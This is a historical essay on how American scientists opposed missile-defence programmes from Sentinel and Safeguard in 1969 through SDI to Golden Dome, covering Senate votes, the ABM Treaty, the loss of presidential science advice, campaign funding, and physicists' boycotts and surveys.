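The Army planned to put Sentinel missiles close to several large cities. In late 1968 physicists from Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago, began explaining to suburban residents what this would mean. Scientists around Boston and Seattle did the same. Many residents had no opinion on decoys but did not want nuclear warheads near their homes. In February 1969 Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, halted work on Sentinel for a review, and the redesign that followed moved most of the sites away from cities. Local protest had changed the plan, which left the protesters with less reason to continue.

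The argument then moved to Washington, where a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee held six days of hearings in March, published as the U.S. Senate's *Strategic and foreign policy implications of ABM systems* (1969). Senators usually heard about weapons from the Pentagon, but this time they heard from its critics, including Bethe and Killian, Eisenhower's first science adviser. David Packard, Laird's deputy, named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as an outside expert he had consulted. Two days later, Panofsky testified that they had only met by chance at an airport.

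The opposition was partly tied to party politics. Senator Edward Kennedy, whom many Democrats expected to run against Nixon in 1972, commissioned a book against the system, which Wiesner edited with the lawyer Abram Chayes. But prominent Democrats also supported the system. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, and Paul Nitze, who had served Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, helped found a committee to support Safeguard, and Senator Henry Jackson of Washington defended it on the Senate floor.

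In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by 10 votes to 7. According to the University of Toronto's *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, the Canadian ambassador reported home that opponents would file a minority report, the first against a major defence system that most commentators could remember. He guessed that the full Senate might divide 51 to 49.

### The votes of August 1969

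John Sherman Cooper, a Kentucky Republican, led the opposition in the Senate with Philip Hart, a Michigan Democrat. Cooper first tried to stop deployment in April 1968, while Johnson was president, by proposing to withhold the money until the system was practicable and its cost reasonably clear. He lost by only 28 votes to 31 (Voteview, *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 397*), and by wider margins that June and October. His first attempt came a month after the *Scientific American* article and before the suburban protests, and it can't have been a move against Nixon, who was not yet in office.

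The Cooper–Hart amendment of 1969 would have banned deployment of Safeguard but allowed research to continue. Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican on the Armed Services Committee, opposed spending anything on Safeguard, even for research. Her first proposal, to cut off both research and deployment, lost 11 to 89. Time reported that Cooper and Hart's supporters, fearing they would lose her vote, then persuaded her to offer a version that spared research on other missile defences. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on that version. The tie was enough to defeat it, but Vice-President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. The Cooper–Hart amendment then failed 49 to 51, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

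*A Comparison of the Voting Records* (McCall, 1976), a White House memorandum on Walter Mondale, Robert Dole and Gerald Ford, recorded how the parties divided on Smith's second amendment and two similar votes.

| Attempt to stop deployment | President | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel construction, 1968 | Johnson | 5 of 19 (26%) | 22 of 54 (41%) |
| Safeguard, August 1969 | Nixon | 14 of 43 (33%) | 36 of 57 (63%) |
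| More Safeguard sites, August 1970 | Nixon | 12 of 42 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |

Both sides drew votes from both parties. Without the 14 Republicans, the opponents would have had 36 votes, and without 21 Democrats Nixon would have lost badly. But the gap between the parties doubled, from about 15 percentage points to about 30, once a Republican president was responsible for the programme. Almost all of the change was among Democrats. The comparison is rough because the three votes concerned different bills and many senators missed the first. The hearings may also have persuaded some Democrats. Still, part of the growth in opposition probably came from senators who found it easier to doubt a missile system when the president asking for it was from the other party.

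Nixon did little to sharpen the division among senators. Time reported that he lobbied dozens of them quietly but "never made it a party issue with Republicans". When he met five Republicans who opposed the missile-defence system a month before the vote, he told them they were free to follow their consciences.

### How much the scientists contributed to the treaty

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two missile-defence sites, one near its capital and one near a missile field. The Senate approved it on 3 August by 88 votes to 2, as the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* recounts. The two dissenters were James Buckley, a New York Conservative who sat with the Republicans, and James Allen, an Alabama Democrat. The treaty stayed in force for thirty years.

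The scientists had argued for something like this outcome, but they had lost the votes that came before it. Supporters of Safeguard claimed that the Soviet Union agreed to limits only because the United States was building something it could trade away. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defence, called the ABM system a "catalyst" for the agreement. Some evidence supports this view. The Soviet premier had rejected limits on missile defences in 1967, but on 27 June 1968, three days after Cooper's second defeat, the Soviet foreign minister announced that his government was ready to discuss them. If the bargaining argument is right, a victory for the scientists in 1969 might have prevented the ABM treaty. The timing is not conclusive, though, because the two governments were about to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and were under pressure to show that they would restrain their own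 nuclear weapons.

Cost also mattered. The 1969 fight was over $759.1 million for the first steps of deployment, and the Vietnam War had made many senators suspicious of Pentagon requests. Time magazine wrote that the ABM had come to symbolize the whole choice between civilian and military priorities. Senator Edmund Muskie was willing to pay for research, but he supported Cooper and Hart because he feared the "costs and consequences" of deploying too early, as he said in a Senate speech printed in the Congressional Record.

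The two former science advisers claimed less than having brought about the treaty. In a 1972 conversation, published in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential advisors why so much secrecy*, Wiesner said that opponents had held the ABM to "a modest waste of money", a couple of billion dollars instead of 40 or 50 billion. He was comparing the actual spending with an expansion he had feared, since the larger figure was roughly the price of a full defence against the Soviet Union, which neither Johnson nor Nixon had asked Congress to build. But he was right that close votes limit what a president can do next. Nixon could not count on the Senate to pay for a much larger system, so he gave up less by agreeing to a treaty that banned one.

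The scientists had more influence on the 1969 debate than on the 1972 treaty. They gave senators without technical training a way to question the Pentagon's experts, and without them the Senate opposition probably would not have come within a vote of winning. The treaty's terms depended more on what the Soviet Union would accept.

### How the President's Science Advisory Committee lost its place

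The President's Science Advisory Committee gave the White House an opinion on technology from outside the agencies that wanted to build it. According to Primack and von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), several hundred scientists served on the committee's panels, and a full-time staff, the Office of Science and Technology, supported the president's science adviser. Kistiakowsky recalled in the Crimson conversation that the committee's early fights with the Pentagon over weapons took place entirely in secret, and he called the public debate "the new phase."

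The two phases overlapped in Garwin's career. He had studied missile defence on the committee's panels, and in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* he describes his article with Bethe as a "physics-based public summary" of that work. In early 1969 he led a review, for the Nixon White House, of a proposed supersonic transport (SST), an American rival to Concorde. The review was strongly critical, but Nixon went ahead with the aircraft and the White House did not release the report. When Representative Henry Reuss asked about it, Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, replied that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that the report was "highly critical" of the programme. *Advice and Dissent* calls this an evident attempt to deceive Reuss.

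Garwin then testified against the aircraft in Congress, using public information and without disclosing the report. The Senate voted 52 to 41 in December 1970 to cut the development money, and the following March it voted 51 to 46 against restoring part of it. By McCall's totals, 17 Republicans voted against the aircraft in the second vote, so here too some members of Nixon's party joined a scientist in opposing his programme.

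In early 1973, weeks after his landslide re-election, Nixon abolished both the committee and the office. He gave some of the science adviser's duties to Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation. Stever (2002) wrote in *In War and Peace* that one immediate reason, and "certainly the one always mentioned", was that the committee's members and consultants had publicly challenged the president on the ABM and the SST while "ostensibly speaking as private citizens".

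This is an argument about confidentiality. A president who thinks his advisers may later testify against him will tell them less, whichever party they vote for. But the dispute was more about loyalty than leaks. Garwin did not reveal the SST report in his testimony, and it became public only in 1971, after a lawsuit. He had used what he knew as a physicist, and one could argue that the White House was disloyal first, by misdescribing his findings. The Scientist's *Mr. President, What About...?*, a report on a later meeting of science advisers, notes that their advice has to be confidential to be useful, yet their authority comes from the public's trust in their expertise.

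There is also evidence that Nixon's White House regarded scientists as political opponents. In April 1969 it withdrew an offer to make Franklin Long, a Cornell chemist, director of the National Science Foundation because he had opposed the ABM. After protests, Nixon admitted that this had been a mistake, but Long no longer wanted the job. Nixon could not dismiss the Republican senators who also opposed the ABM, and he had told them to follow their consciences. In 1973 the Senate's Watergate investigation made public a White House list of political enemies that included, without explanation, Wiesner and Jeremy Stone, the director of the Federation of American Scientists. Wiesner had both campaigned for Democrats and fought the ABM, so it is unclear which put him on the list.

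The order of events counts against Greenberg's view that the 1964 campaign helped to destroy the committee. Nixon kept it for four years and appointed his own members to it. Relations had also begun to deteriorate under a Democrat. Wiesner said that Johnson already had differences with the scientists over the space programme when he became president, before many of his former supporters turned against him over Vietnam. Nixon's 1973 reorganisation also abolished the National Aeronautics and Space Council and the Office of Emergency Preparedness, neither of which had campaigned against a candidate. He wanted a smaller White House staff, and the science advisers had given him little reason to keep them.

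On balance, public dissent explains the abolition better than partisanship. Partisan suspicion probably made the dissent harder for Nixon to forgive, since he had reason to think that some critics of his missile defence would have criticised him anyway. No document has shown that he was punishing scientists for opposing Goldwater.

The loss of access lasted about three years. A National Academy of Sciences committee under Killian recommended a new advisory body in 1974, and Gerald Ford, who replaced Nixon that August, was willing to have one. In May 1976 he signed a law creating the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Stever became its first director. Kennedy had set up the earlier office through a reorganisation plan, and Nixon had removed it the same way. Because the new office rests on a statute, a president can ignore it or leave its top post empty but cannot abolish it without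 Congress. The law did not bring back the old committee, but a Republican president signed it, which suggests that the party as a whole had not turned against scientific advice.

### The Council for a Livable World

Leo Szilard, a physicist whose warnings had helped start the atomic bomb project, founded the Council for a Livable World in 1962. In a memorandum to possible supporters, he argued that distinguished scientists who came to Washington "would be heard, but they might not be listened to" if they could deliver neither votes nor money. He proposed combining "the sweet voice of reason" with campaign contributions. Supporters would give 1 or 2% of their income to the candidates the Council identified as needing it most. They would make out their cheques to the candidates and send them to the Council to pass on. Twenty thousand people earning $10,000 a year could provide $2 million to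 $4 million annually.

Most of the money went to Senate races. The Senate approves treaties, and campaigns cost less in small states, which have as many senators as large ones. In 1962 the Council passed more than $20,000 to George McGovern, who won in South Dakota by a few hundred votes. Szilard listed two other successful candidates that year and about $34,000 in all. Physics Today later reported more than $58,000 for six senators, but it may have counted gifts not made through the Council. The total rose to $124,000 in 1964.

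The Council for a Livable World looked for close races between candidates whose views were far apart, and it would support candidates from either party. Its 1966 funds, expected to exceed $100,000, went largely to Lee Metcalf of Montana and Roy Romer of Colorado, both Democrats, and to Mark Hatfield, the Republican governor of Oregon. Hatfield won and in 1969 voted against the Safeguard missile-defence system. But the Council had close ties to the Democrats from early on. In April 1964 Senator Joseph Clark, a Democrat, telephoned to ask for money for his preferred candidate in Pennsylvania's Democratic primary, according to a memorandum in the Council's papers.

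By 1973 the Council for a Livable World was recruiting from the mailing list of McGovern's failed presidential campaign, and it more than doubled its supporters within the year. Its *Washington Bulletin* (1973) named 16 senators whose records the Council admired and warned that the defeat of even a few would be a victory for the Nixon administration. Four of them were Republicans: George Aiken, Jacob Javits, Charles Mathias and Richard Schweiker. Republicans therefore made up 25% of the list, about the same as their 28% share of the votes against Safeguard in 1969.

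The Council did not always support senators who voted as it wanted on missile defence. According to a later Maine campaign's statement on Daily Kos, in 1972 it backed William Hathaway, the Democrat who unseated Margaret Chase Smith. Smith had been among the most determined opponents of Safeguard, but she was a hawk on most other military questions.

There seems to be no complete count of the Council for a Livable World's endorsements by party, but the candidates on partial lists from recent years are mostly Democrats. All ten winners named for 2014 in its *Senate Victories* are Democrats, as are all 13 in its *House Victories*. That year it also endorsed the Democratic challenger to Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine. It has supported at least one independent, Angus King, also of Maine. The candidates named on its 2026 donation page, Jon Ossoff, Eugene Vindman and Jonathan Nez,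 are Democrats, and the Council tells donors there that "progressives aim to flip both the Senate and House".

The Council for a Livable World still points out, correctly, that it has endorsed Republicans, Democrats and independents, and that nuclear arms control has historically been a nonpartisan issue. But the liberal Republicans it used to support retired or lost, and their party chose few successors who shared their views on arms control. This partisan sorting would have left the Council with few Republicans to endorse even if it had tried hard to find them. Its appeals to "progressives" would not have helped it find new ones.

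The Council has lasted far longer than Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey. It raised over $2.1 million in the 2012 election cycle and $1.5 million in the 2020 cycle. The 1964 total would be worth roughly $1.3 million today, so its spending power has grown little in over half a century, while Senate campaigns have become far more expensive. Its position also resembles capture, because a Democrat who disappoints it need not fear that it will fund a Republican. It can still choose among Democrats, by giving money to one incumbent and not another or by taking sides in a primary.

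## Opposition to the Strategic Defense Initiative and its aftermath, 1983 to 2026

In a television speech on 23 March 1983, President Reagan proposed the kind of nationwide defence that the ABM Treaty, then almost eleven years old, prohibited. He asked Americans to imagine that "we could intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our own soil" (quoted in Reagan Library, 2025), and called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The speech led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a Pentagon research programme that critics soon nicknamed "Star Wars".

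Reagan had consulted few scientists, and even George Keyworth, his science adviser, learned of the plan only days before the speech. Nixon had abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee ten years earlier, and the weaker council that advised Keyworth had little chance to review the idea. Physicists therefore publicly raised doubts that they might once have raised in private. Their campaign can't have caused their exclusion, because they were excluded before it began.

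### The technical objections

A long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and fall through the atmosphere in less than a minute. SDI's planners wanted to attack at every stage, but especially while the engines were burning, because the missile is then a bright target that has not yet released its warheads and decoys. The weapons would have to be in orbit overhead to reach it in time. The early proposals included lasers, particle beams and small rockets on satellites.

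Critics replied that the Soviet Union could build missiles with shorter burn times, leaving the satellites too little time to fire. It could also attack the satellites, which follow predictable orbits. Any warheads that got through would travel among balloons and other decoys, the problem that Bethe and Garwin had described in 1968. Cruise missiles and bombers would fly underneath the system. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on Navy software, resigned from an SDI advisory panel in 1985 because he thought nobody could trust the program that would run the defence without a full test, which only a nuclear war could provide.

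Much of the argument was about how good the defence had to be. A shield for cities has to be nearly perfect, since one warhead can destroy a city, while a defence of missile silos can be useful if it stops half of an attack. SDI officials complained that physicists kept attacking a perfect defence that nobody was planning. But the physicists had not invented this aim. In the White House's *Presenting the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), a directive meant to make the government's public statements more precise, Reagan still described a future in which national security would not depend on the threat of nuclear retaliation.

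### What one more missile costs each side

Paul Nitze, the Democrat who had helped found a committee to support Safeguard in 1969, was advising Reagan on arms control by 1985. In a speech that February, he set two tests for any SDI system, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. It had to be able to survive an attack, and adding to the defence had to be cheaper than adding to the offence, or the Soviet Union could build more warheads until it overwhelmed the system.

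The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives figures that illustrate the cost test for space-based interceptors. The society, the main professional body for American physicists, considered a defence against North Korea. Satellites in low orbit are always moving, so only a few are close enough to the launch site at any moment. The defender would need about 500 interceptors in orbit to have one within range when a single liquid-fuelled missile takes off, with 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. If North Korea launched ten missiles together, the defender would need about 5,500, because each missile requires its own interceptor within range.

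Those 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to build and launch, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile in the salvo. North Korea could add another missile for about $20 million. The defender would therefore spend 500 to 900 times as much as the attacker, which the American Physical Society rounds to 1,000. If cheaper rockets and satellites cut the defender's costs to a tenth, it would still spend 50 to 90 times as much. Solid-fuelled missiles burn out sooner, so defending against ten of them would require about 36,000 interceptors.

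These figures can't be applied directly to SDI. The Soviet Union's silos were spread over a much larger area than North Korea, so more of the satellites would have been useful at once. It also had some 1,400 long-range missiles, many with several warheads. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* (mid-1980s) argued that critics were assuming old technology and that the cost ratio was no longer a sound reason to oppose SDI. Heritage was right that costs would change. The Congressional Budget Office found that launch costs had fallen by 90% since the early 2000s, according to Defense News' *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (2025). But this lowered earlier cost estimates for space-based systems by no more than about 40%, because the interceptors are also expensive.

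### Advertisements, a boycott and a letter

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which MIT researchers founded in 1969, ran the most visible campaign against SDI. The UCS spent $90,000 in spring 1985, mostly to reach people in Washington, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. In its television commercial, a boy with a teddy bear sang "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" until an explosion filled the screen. About 1,000 scientists had signed the group's statement, including 54 Nobel laureates and 700 members of the National Academy of Sciences.

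In a full-page newspaper advertisement, UCS called SDI technologically naive, militarily foolhardy, economically ruinous and morally repugnant. Physicists had special authority only on the first charge. They could say how much power a laser needed, but their training did not qualify them to judge whether weapons in space were immoral. Arno Penzias, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Bell Labs, refused to sign the UCS statement and called it "more polemic than science". He did not endorse SDI either, and thought scientists should wait for the evidence before taking sides.

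In the spring of 1985 the SDI office began recruiting academic researchers and described their response as "immediate and overwhelming". Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded by organising a boycott, pledging neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. In extracts published by the American Physical Society, the signers argue that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" when its managers wanted prestigious institutions involved to win over Congress.

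This suspicion was well founded. James Ionson, who ran the SDI office's university research, had told academics that their participation would add prestige to the program and encourage Congress to fund it more generously. Paul Gray, the president of MIT, objected that the office was using universities as political instruments. "This university will not be so used," he said. MIT still let individual researchers accept the money.

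By May 1986 some 6,500 people had signed, 3,700 of them faculty members and 2,800 graduate students. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (1986). John Kogut, an Illinois physicist and one of the organisers, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. He was writing to promote the boycott, but his figure is close to the earlier count.

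The boycott did not leave SDI short of researchers. The SDI office said it received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in early 1986, ten times as many as it could fund. Ionson said most of the signers worked in fields the programme could not use. Lisbeth Gronlund, a Cornell graduate student who helped organise the pledge, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. The pledge was more useful for showing Congress that physicists in the best departments did not want the money.

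Researchers in industrial and government laboratories could not easily sign such a pledge, because they rarely chose who paid for their work and might have had to resign. *Open Letter to Congress* (Anderson, Backus and colleagues, 1986), dated 19 June, gave them a milder alternative. It asked Congress to limit SDI to "exploratory research" while it compared the programme's costs and risks with those of other policies. The letter did not call anything immoral or ask anyone to refuse funds. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory agency of Congress that a Republican majority closed in 1995, had already raised serious questions about SDI's scale, and the letter urged Congress to heed them.

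The letter's 14 sponsors would have been hard to dismiss as campus radicals, since they included a former head of theoretical physics at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and Jack Kerrebrock, who had held a senior post at NASA under Reagan. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Labs, said the letter was a response to SDI officials who claimed that their opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

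### The American Physical Society's report of 1987

While the petitions were circulating, an American Physical Society panel was studying directed-energy weapons, the lasers and particle beams of the original plan. Nicolaas Bloembergen of Harvard and Kumar Patel of Bell Labs led the panel, and its members had access to classified research. So physicists still had some access to the Pentagon, even at the height of the dispute.

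In its April 1987 report, the panel concluded that even the best candidate weapons needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider them for missile defence. It estimated that researchers would need another decade or more just to judge whether the weapons could work. Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons* observed that these findings cast doubt on recent decisions to deploy a simple form of SDI quickly. SDI's supporters objected that the panel had interpreted its subject too broadly.

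The critics were partly right. The first systems the Pentagon wanted to deploy would have used small rockets, so doubts about lasers did not rule them out. But Reagan's larger aim depended on technology that would eventually defeat Soviet countermeasures, and the panel was well qualified to judge how far off that technology was. Of all the opposition to SDI, the panel's report stayed closest to physicists' expertise, yet its critics still treated it as a political act.

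### What 549 physicists thought

Petitions record only the views of people who choose to sign them, so UCS hired Peter D. Hart Research Associates to survey physicists by telephone and published the results in March 1986. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that interviewers spoke for about 25 minutes each with 549 people chosen at random from the American Physical Society's 1985 membership directory. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

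| Stage of the programme | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Deploying them | 23% | 62% |

The physicists thought, by 54% to 29%, that SDI was a step in the wrong direction. About two-thirds doubted it could protect the whole population, although more of them agreed than disagreed that missile defence could protect silos. They expected, by 83% to 11%, that the Soviet Union would find effective countermeasures to a defence that worked against its existing weapons. Opposition was strongest among those who said they knew the most about SDI.

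The survey's results don't look slanted to please its sponsor, although the sponsor had a cause to promote and Hart had been Walter Mondale's pollster in the 1984 presidential campaign. Three-quarters of the physicists supported SDI research, which the boycotters were refusing to do. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), a short news item, reported only the physicists' doubts about protecting the population and the countermeasures they expected, so a reader would have thought physicists more hostile to the programme than they were.

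Among the physicists, 28% called themselves Republicans, not far from the share of the general public who did so in polls at the time. They were almost evenly divided on Reagan's overall performance, with 47% approving and 50% disapproving. If dislike of Reagan had driven their views on SDI, the split on SDI should have been much closer to the split on his performance. Some physicists must have approved of the president but opposed deploying his missile defence.

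Another survey that spring had flaws that the Hart poll avoided. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist who had led a campaign against the supersonic transport, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. He opened his letter by calling SDI "doomed to failure". Of the 530 who replied, 461 opposed the programme and 20 supported it. Many eminent scientists were therefore against SDI, but the percentages can't be used to estimate opinion across the academy, because the letter was slanted and only about a third of the members replied.

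Most of the public, by contrast, thought a Star Wars system could work. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll in January 1985, 62% said it could and 23% said it could not. Ten months later, after the UCS advertisements and the start of the boycott, the figures were 58% and 27%. The change was small, and no poll has shown that scientists caused it.

### How the opposition came to look partisan

The Democratic Party had taken up the scientists' cause by then. Mondale promised to keep weapons out of space and attacked Star Wars in television commercials during the 1984 campaign. UCS had published its first report against SDI that March, months before the Democrats nominated Mondale. As a tax-exempt charity, it could not endorse a candidate. Scientists also do not seem to have organised for Mondale on the scale of Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey. But after the campaign, any voter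 who heard a physicist criticise Star Wars could recognise the criticism as a Democratic position. Reagan had also won 49 states, so his supporters could say that the public had already decided the issue.

Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist who had written a best-selling book for Goldwater's campaign in 1964, argued that the critics, among whom she named Bethe, Garwin and UCS, were using their scientific case as a cover for their politics. She wrote that scientists had every right to political opinions, but that these deserved no more respect as science than a doctor's political opinions did as medicine. She thought the real issue was whether America had the will to defend itself.

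Schlafly's principle was sound, and it applied to much of the UCS advertisement. She could also point to a real mistake. In its first report, UCS estimated that a laser defence would need 2,400 satellites, then cut the figure to about 300 later that year after critics found errors. Schlafly claimed that the estimate had since fallen below 100 and that Bethe had lost "all the scientific arguments". The American Physical Society's report contradicted the second claim, finding the lasers much further from being useful than SDI's supporters had suggested. Even so, UCS had given its opponents an error they could cite for years. It could have avoided this damage to its credibility by checking its calculations, whatever its relations with the Democrats.

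Some scientists organised in support of SDI. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, was acting chairman of the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. It had about 90 members in the spring of 1986, roughly half of them physicists, including John Wheeler and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. The committee argued that it was "unscientific and unwise" to oppose a research programme at such an early stage.

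Seitz had also founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 with the physicists Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg to make the public case for SDI, and the institute later disputed climate science. Both organisations were counter-expert groups, and they represented a real minority. The Hart poll suggests that more than a quarter of physicists did not think SDI a step in the wrong direction. But there were only 90 members to 6,500 signatures, a much smaller share. A journalist who quoted one eminent physicist from each side would have made the profession look evenly divided.

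Meanwhile the SDI office and its critics were talking to each other less. The American Physical Society held sessions on SDI at its meeting in Washington in April 1986. One official from the SDI office came late and left early, and two others due to speak at the evening session didn't come. Simon Worden, an assistant to the programme's director, said the session looked like "an occasion to beat up on SDI". At that session Vera Kistiakowsky, an MIT physicist and the daughter of Eisenhower's science adviser, argued that SDI was bad for science and the universities.

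According to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, people at the meeting frequently cited a critical report by aides to three Democratic senators, William Proxmire, Bennett Johnston and Lawton Chiles. The aides had interviewed more than 75 people who worked on SDI and found nothing to justify the SDI office's claims of "genuine breakthroughs". Democrats, in turn, were using arguments from SDI's critics.

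In the Senate, however, each side still drew votes from both parties. In August 1986 Johnston tried to reduce SDI's budget and failed by a single vote, 49 to 50. There were only 47 Democrats in the Senate, so at least two Republicans must have voted with him. He tried again in September 1987, when there were 54 Democrats. The Senate split 50 to 50, and Vice-President George Bush cast the deciding vote for SDI, much as Agnew had voted for Safeguard in 1969. At least four Democrats must have sided with Reagan.

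### The dispute over the boycott

Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had directed the Pentagon's advanced research agency in the early 1960s, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he warned against pressing colleagues about what research to do, or whose money to accept, to send political messages. Academics constantly judge one another's work when they decide whom to hire, publish and promote, and Ruina thought this system would suffer if they also judged which causes were just.

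A young physicist in a department where most of the professors had signed might well have hesitated to apply for an SDI grant. The pledge was voluntary, but it committed its signers to "encourage others to join us", and a junior colleague would have found some of that encouragement hard to refuse. This objection is stronger than Schlafly's because it holds even if the signers were right about SDI.

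The boycotters could answer that the government had politicised the money first, by counting on universities to impress Congress. Kogut argued that an unusual step was justified because space weapons would "threaten and invite a first strike" and make nuclear war more likely. The Pentagon was also applying pressure. In July 1985 Donald Hicks told the senators considering his appointment as undersecretary of defence that he was "not particularly interested" in funding researchers who publicly opposed the department's aims, "even for basic research".

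Unlike Hicks, the boycotters could not cut off an opponent's grant. Signers mainly gave up money they might otherwise have received. But colleagues have some power over a scientist's career, and the pledge gave SDI's supporters a reason to call its signers intolerant. The laboratory scientists made much the same case in their open letter to Congress without asking anyone to turn down a grant.

### What the opponents won

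SDI received about $1.4 billion in its first full budget, for 1985, and about $3.6 billion a year by the end of the decade. But Congress cut Reagan's request every year, usually by a fifth to a third. It made the first of these cuts in 1984, before the boycott pledge existed, so the pledge can't have caused all of them.

The federal deficit gave Congress another reason to economise. In December 1985 it passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic cuts if the deficit did not fall, and the total defence spending it authorised began to decline after inflation. SDI was an obvious place to save because its backers wanted to double its size. But the deficit does not explain why senators chose to cut SDI and not some other weapon, and the scientists' opposition probably influenced that choice. Johnston could point to Nobel laureates who doubted that the system would work. He would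 have found it harder to come within a vote of winning if physicists had supported SDI as they had supported the atomic bomb project.

Congress approved SDI's largest budget, about $4.1 billion for fiscal 1992, just as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Iraqi missile attacks during the Gulf War had made missile defence popular again, and President Bush had redesigned the system to stop a small attack from any country. Funding fell only after Bill Clinton, a Democrat, took office. In May 1993 his defence secretary, Les Aspin, ended SDI and announced that the "Star Wars era" was over. By then the programme had spent roughly $30 billion and had deployed nothing in space.

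The scientists' influence is easier to see in the limits Congress put on SDI. In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted a new reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed it to test weapons in space. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat known as a hawk, rejected it, and in 1987 Congress refused to pay for such tests. UCS and other critics had been arguing for years that SDI would break the treaty. Nunn's legal research and his standing on defence probably influenced other senators more, but the scientists had helped to make the treaty an issue.

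The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was anxious to stop SDI, and its supporters argue that this fear brought him to negotiate and strained an economy that was already failing. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 he offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if Reagan would keep SDI in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The offer shows that SDI worried him, but in 1987 he dropped the condition and signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles while SDI continued. Soviet scientists had been telling him that countermeasures would be cheap, as their American counterparts had also said.

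The opponents' gains lasted for very different lengths of time. UCS was still working on missile defence in 2026, while the boycott lost its purpose when SDI ended. The policy against weapons in space outlasted SDI by about thirty years. The critics never had access to Reagan's White House, but they gained some in Congress, mostly among Democrats. Their credibility with Republicans is harder to judge because no survey measured it before and after the campaign.

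### Missile defence returns, 1994 to 2002

In September 1994 Republican candidates for the House signed the Contract with America, a list of bills they promised to bring to a vote, which included a call for a national missile defence. The Republicans won control of both chambers that November. Missile defence was now more closely tied to one party than it had been in the 1980s, but the party was not yet united behind it. In February 1995 the House voted 218 to 212 to put military readiness ahead of missile defence, with 24 Republicans joining the Democrats. Later that year Clinton vetoed a defence bill partly because it would have required the Pentagon to deploy a system by 2003.

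Concern about North Korea then led many Democrats to support missile defence. In July 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former Republican defence secretary, warned that North Korea and Iran could build missiles able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. Garwin, a member of the commission, believed the threat was real and signed its unanimous report. He still thought the proposed defence would fail against simple countermeasures, but Republicans cited the commission as a reason to deploy one. In August North Korea launched a rocket over Japan.

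The National Missile Defense Act of 1999 made it national policy to deploy a defence against "limited" attack as soon as technologically possible. The Senate passed it by 97 votes to 3, and the House gave final approval by 345 to 71. The three senators who voted against it, Richard Durbin, Patrick Leahy and Paul Wellstone, were all Democrats, but 42 other Democratic senators voted for it.

The Act was less of a commitment than those margins suggest. It set no date or budget, and senators had added a statement that the United States would continue to seek reductions in Russia's nuclear forces, which was enough for Clinton to drop his veto threat. Voting for it also suited Democrats who did not want to be called weak on defence before an election. The scientists who opposed deployment had few allies left by then, and no prospect of finding more among the Republicans. This looks like capture,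 though the rocket launch had changed the facts about the missile threat as well as the politics.

The critics had more success in 2000. In July, fifty Nobel laureates signed a letter, organised by the Federation of American Scientists, urging Clinton not to deploy the system. In September, after two failed interception tests that year, he left the decision to the next president. The failed tests probably persuaded him more than the letter did, but the critics had predicted failures of that kind.

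In December 2001, less than a year after taking office, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. Trachtenberg (2025) explains in *Defending America* that the aim was to allow a limited defence against countries such as North Korea. Neither chamber of Congress voted on the withdrawal. The treaty's broad bipartisan support in 1972 did not make it any harder for a single president to end it thirty years later.

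Barack Obama kept the new system and, as Trachtenberg notes, did not try to build one against Russia or China. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from the policy, which made a larger defence possible. Joe Biden's administration also kept the interceptors in Alaska and California. The 1999 Act, which both parties supported, had made missile defence part of policy, and it remained so through four changes of the president's party.

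### Golden Dome

On 27 January 2025, President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole country, including interceptors in space. He later named it Golden Dome and said it would cost $175 billion and be ready before he left office. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities he had ordered would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, the programme's director, has objected that such estimates are made by multiplying the price of older systems.

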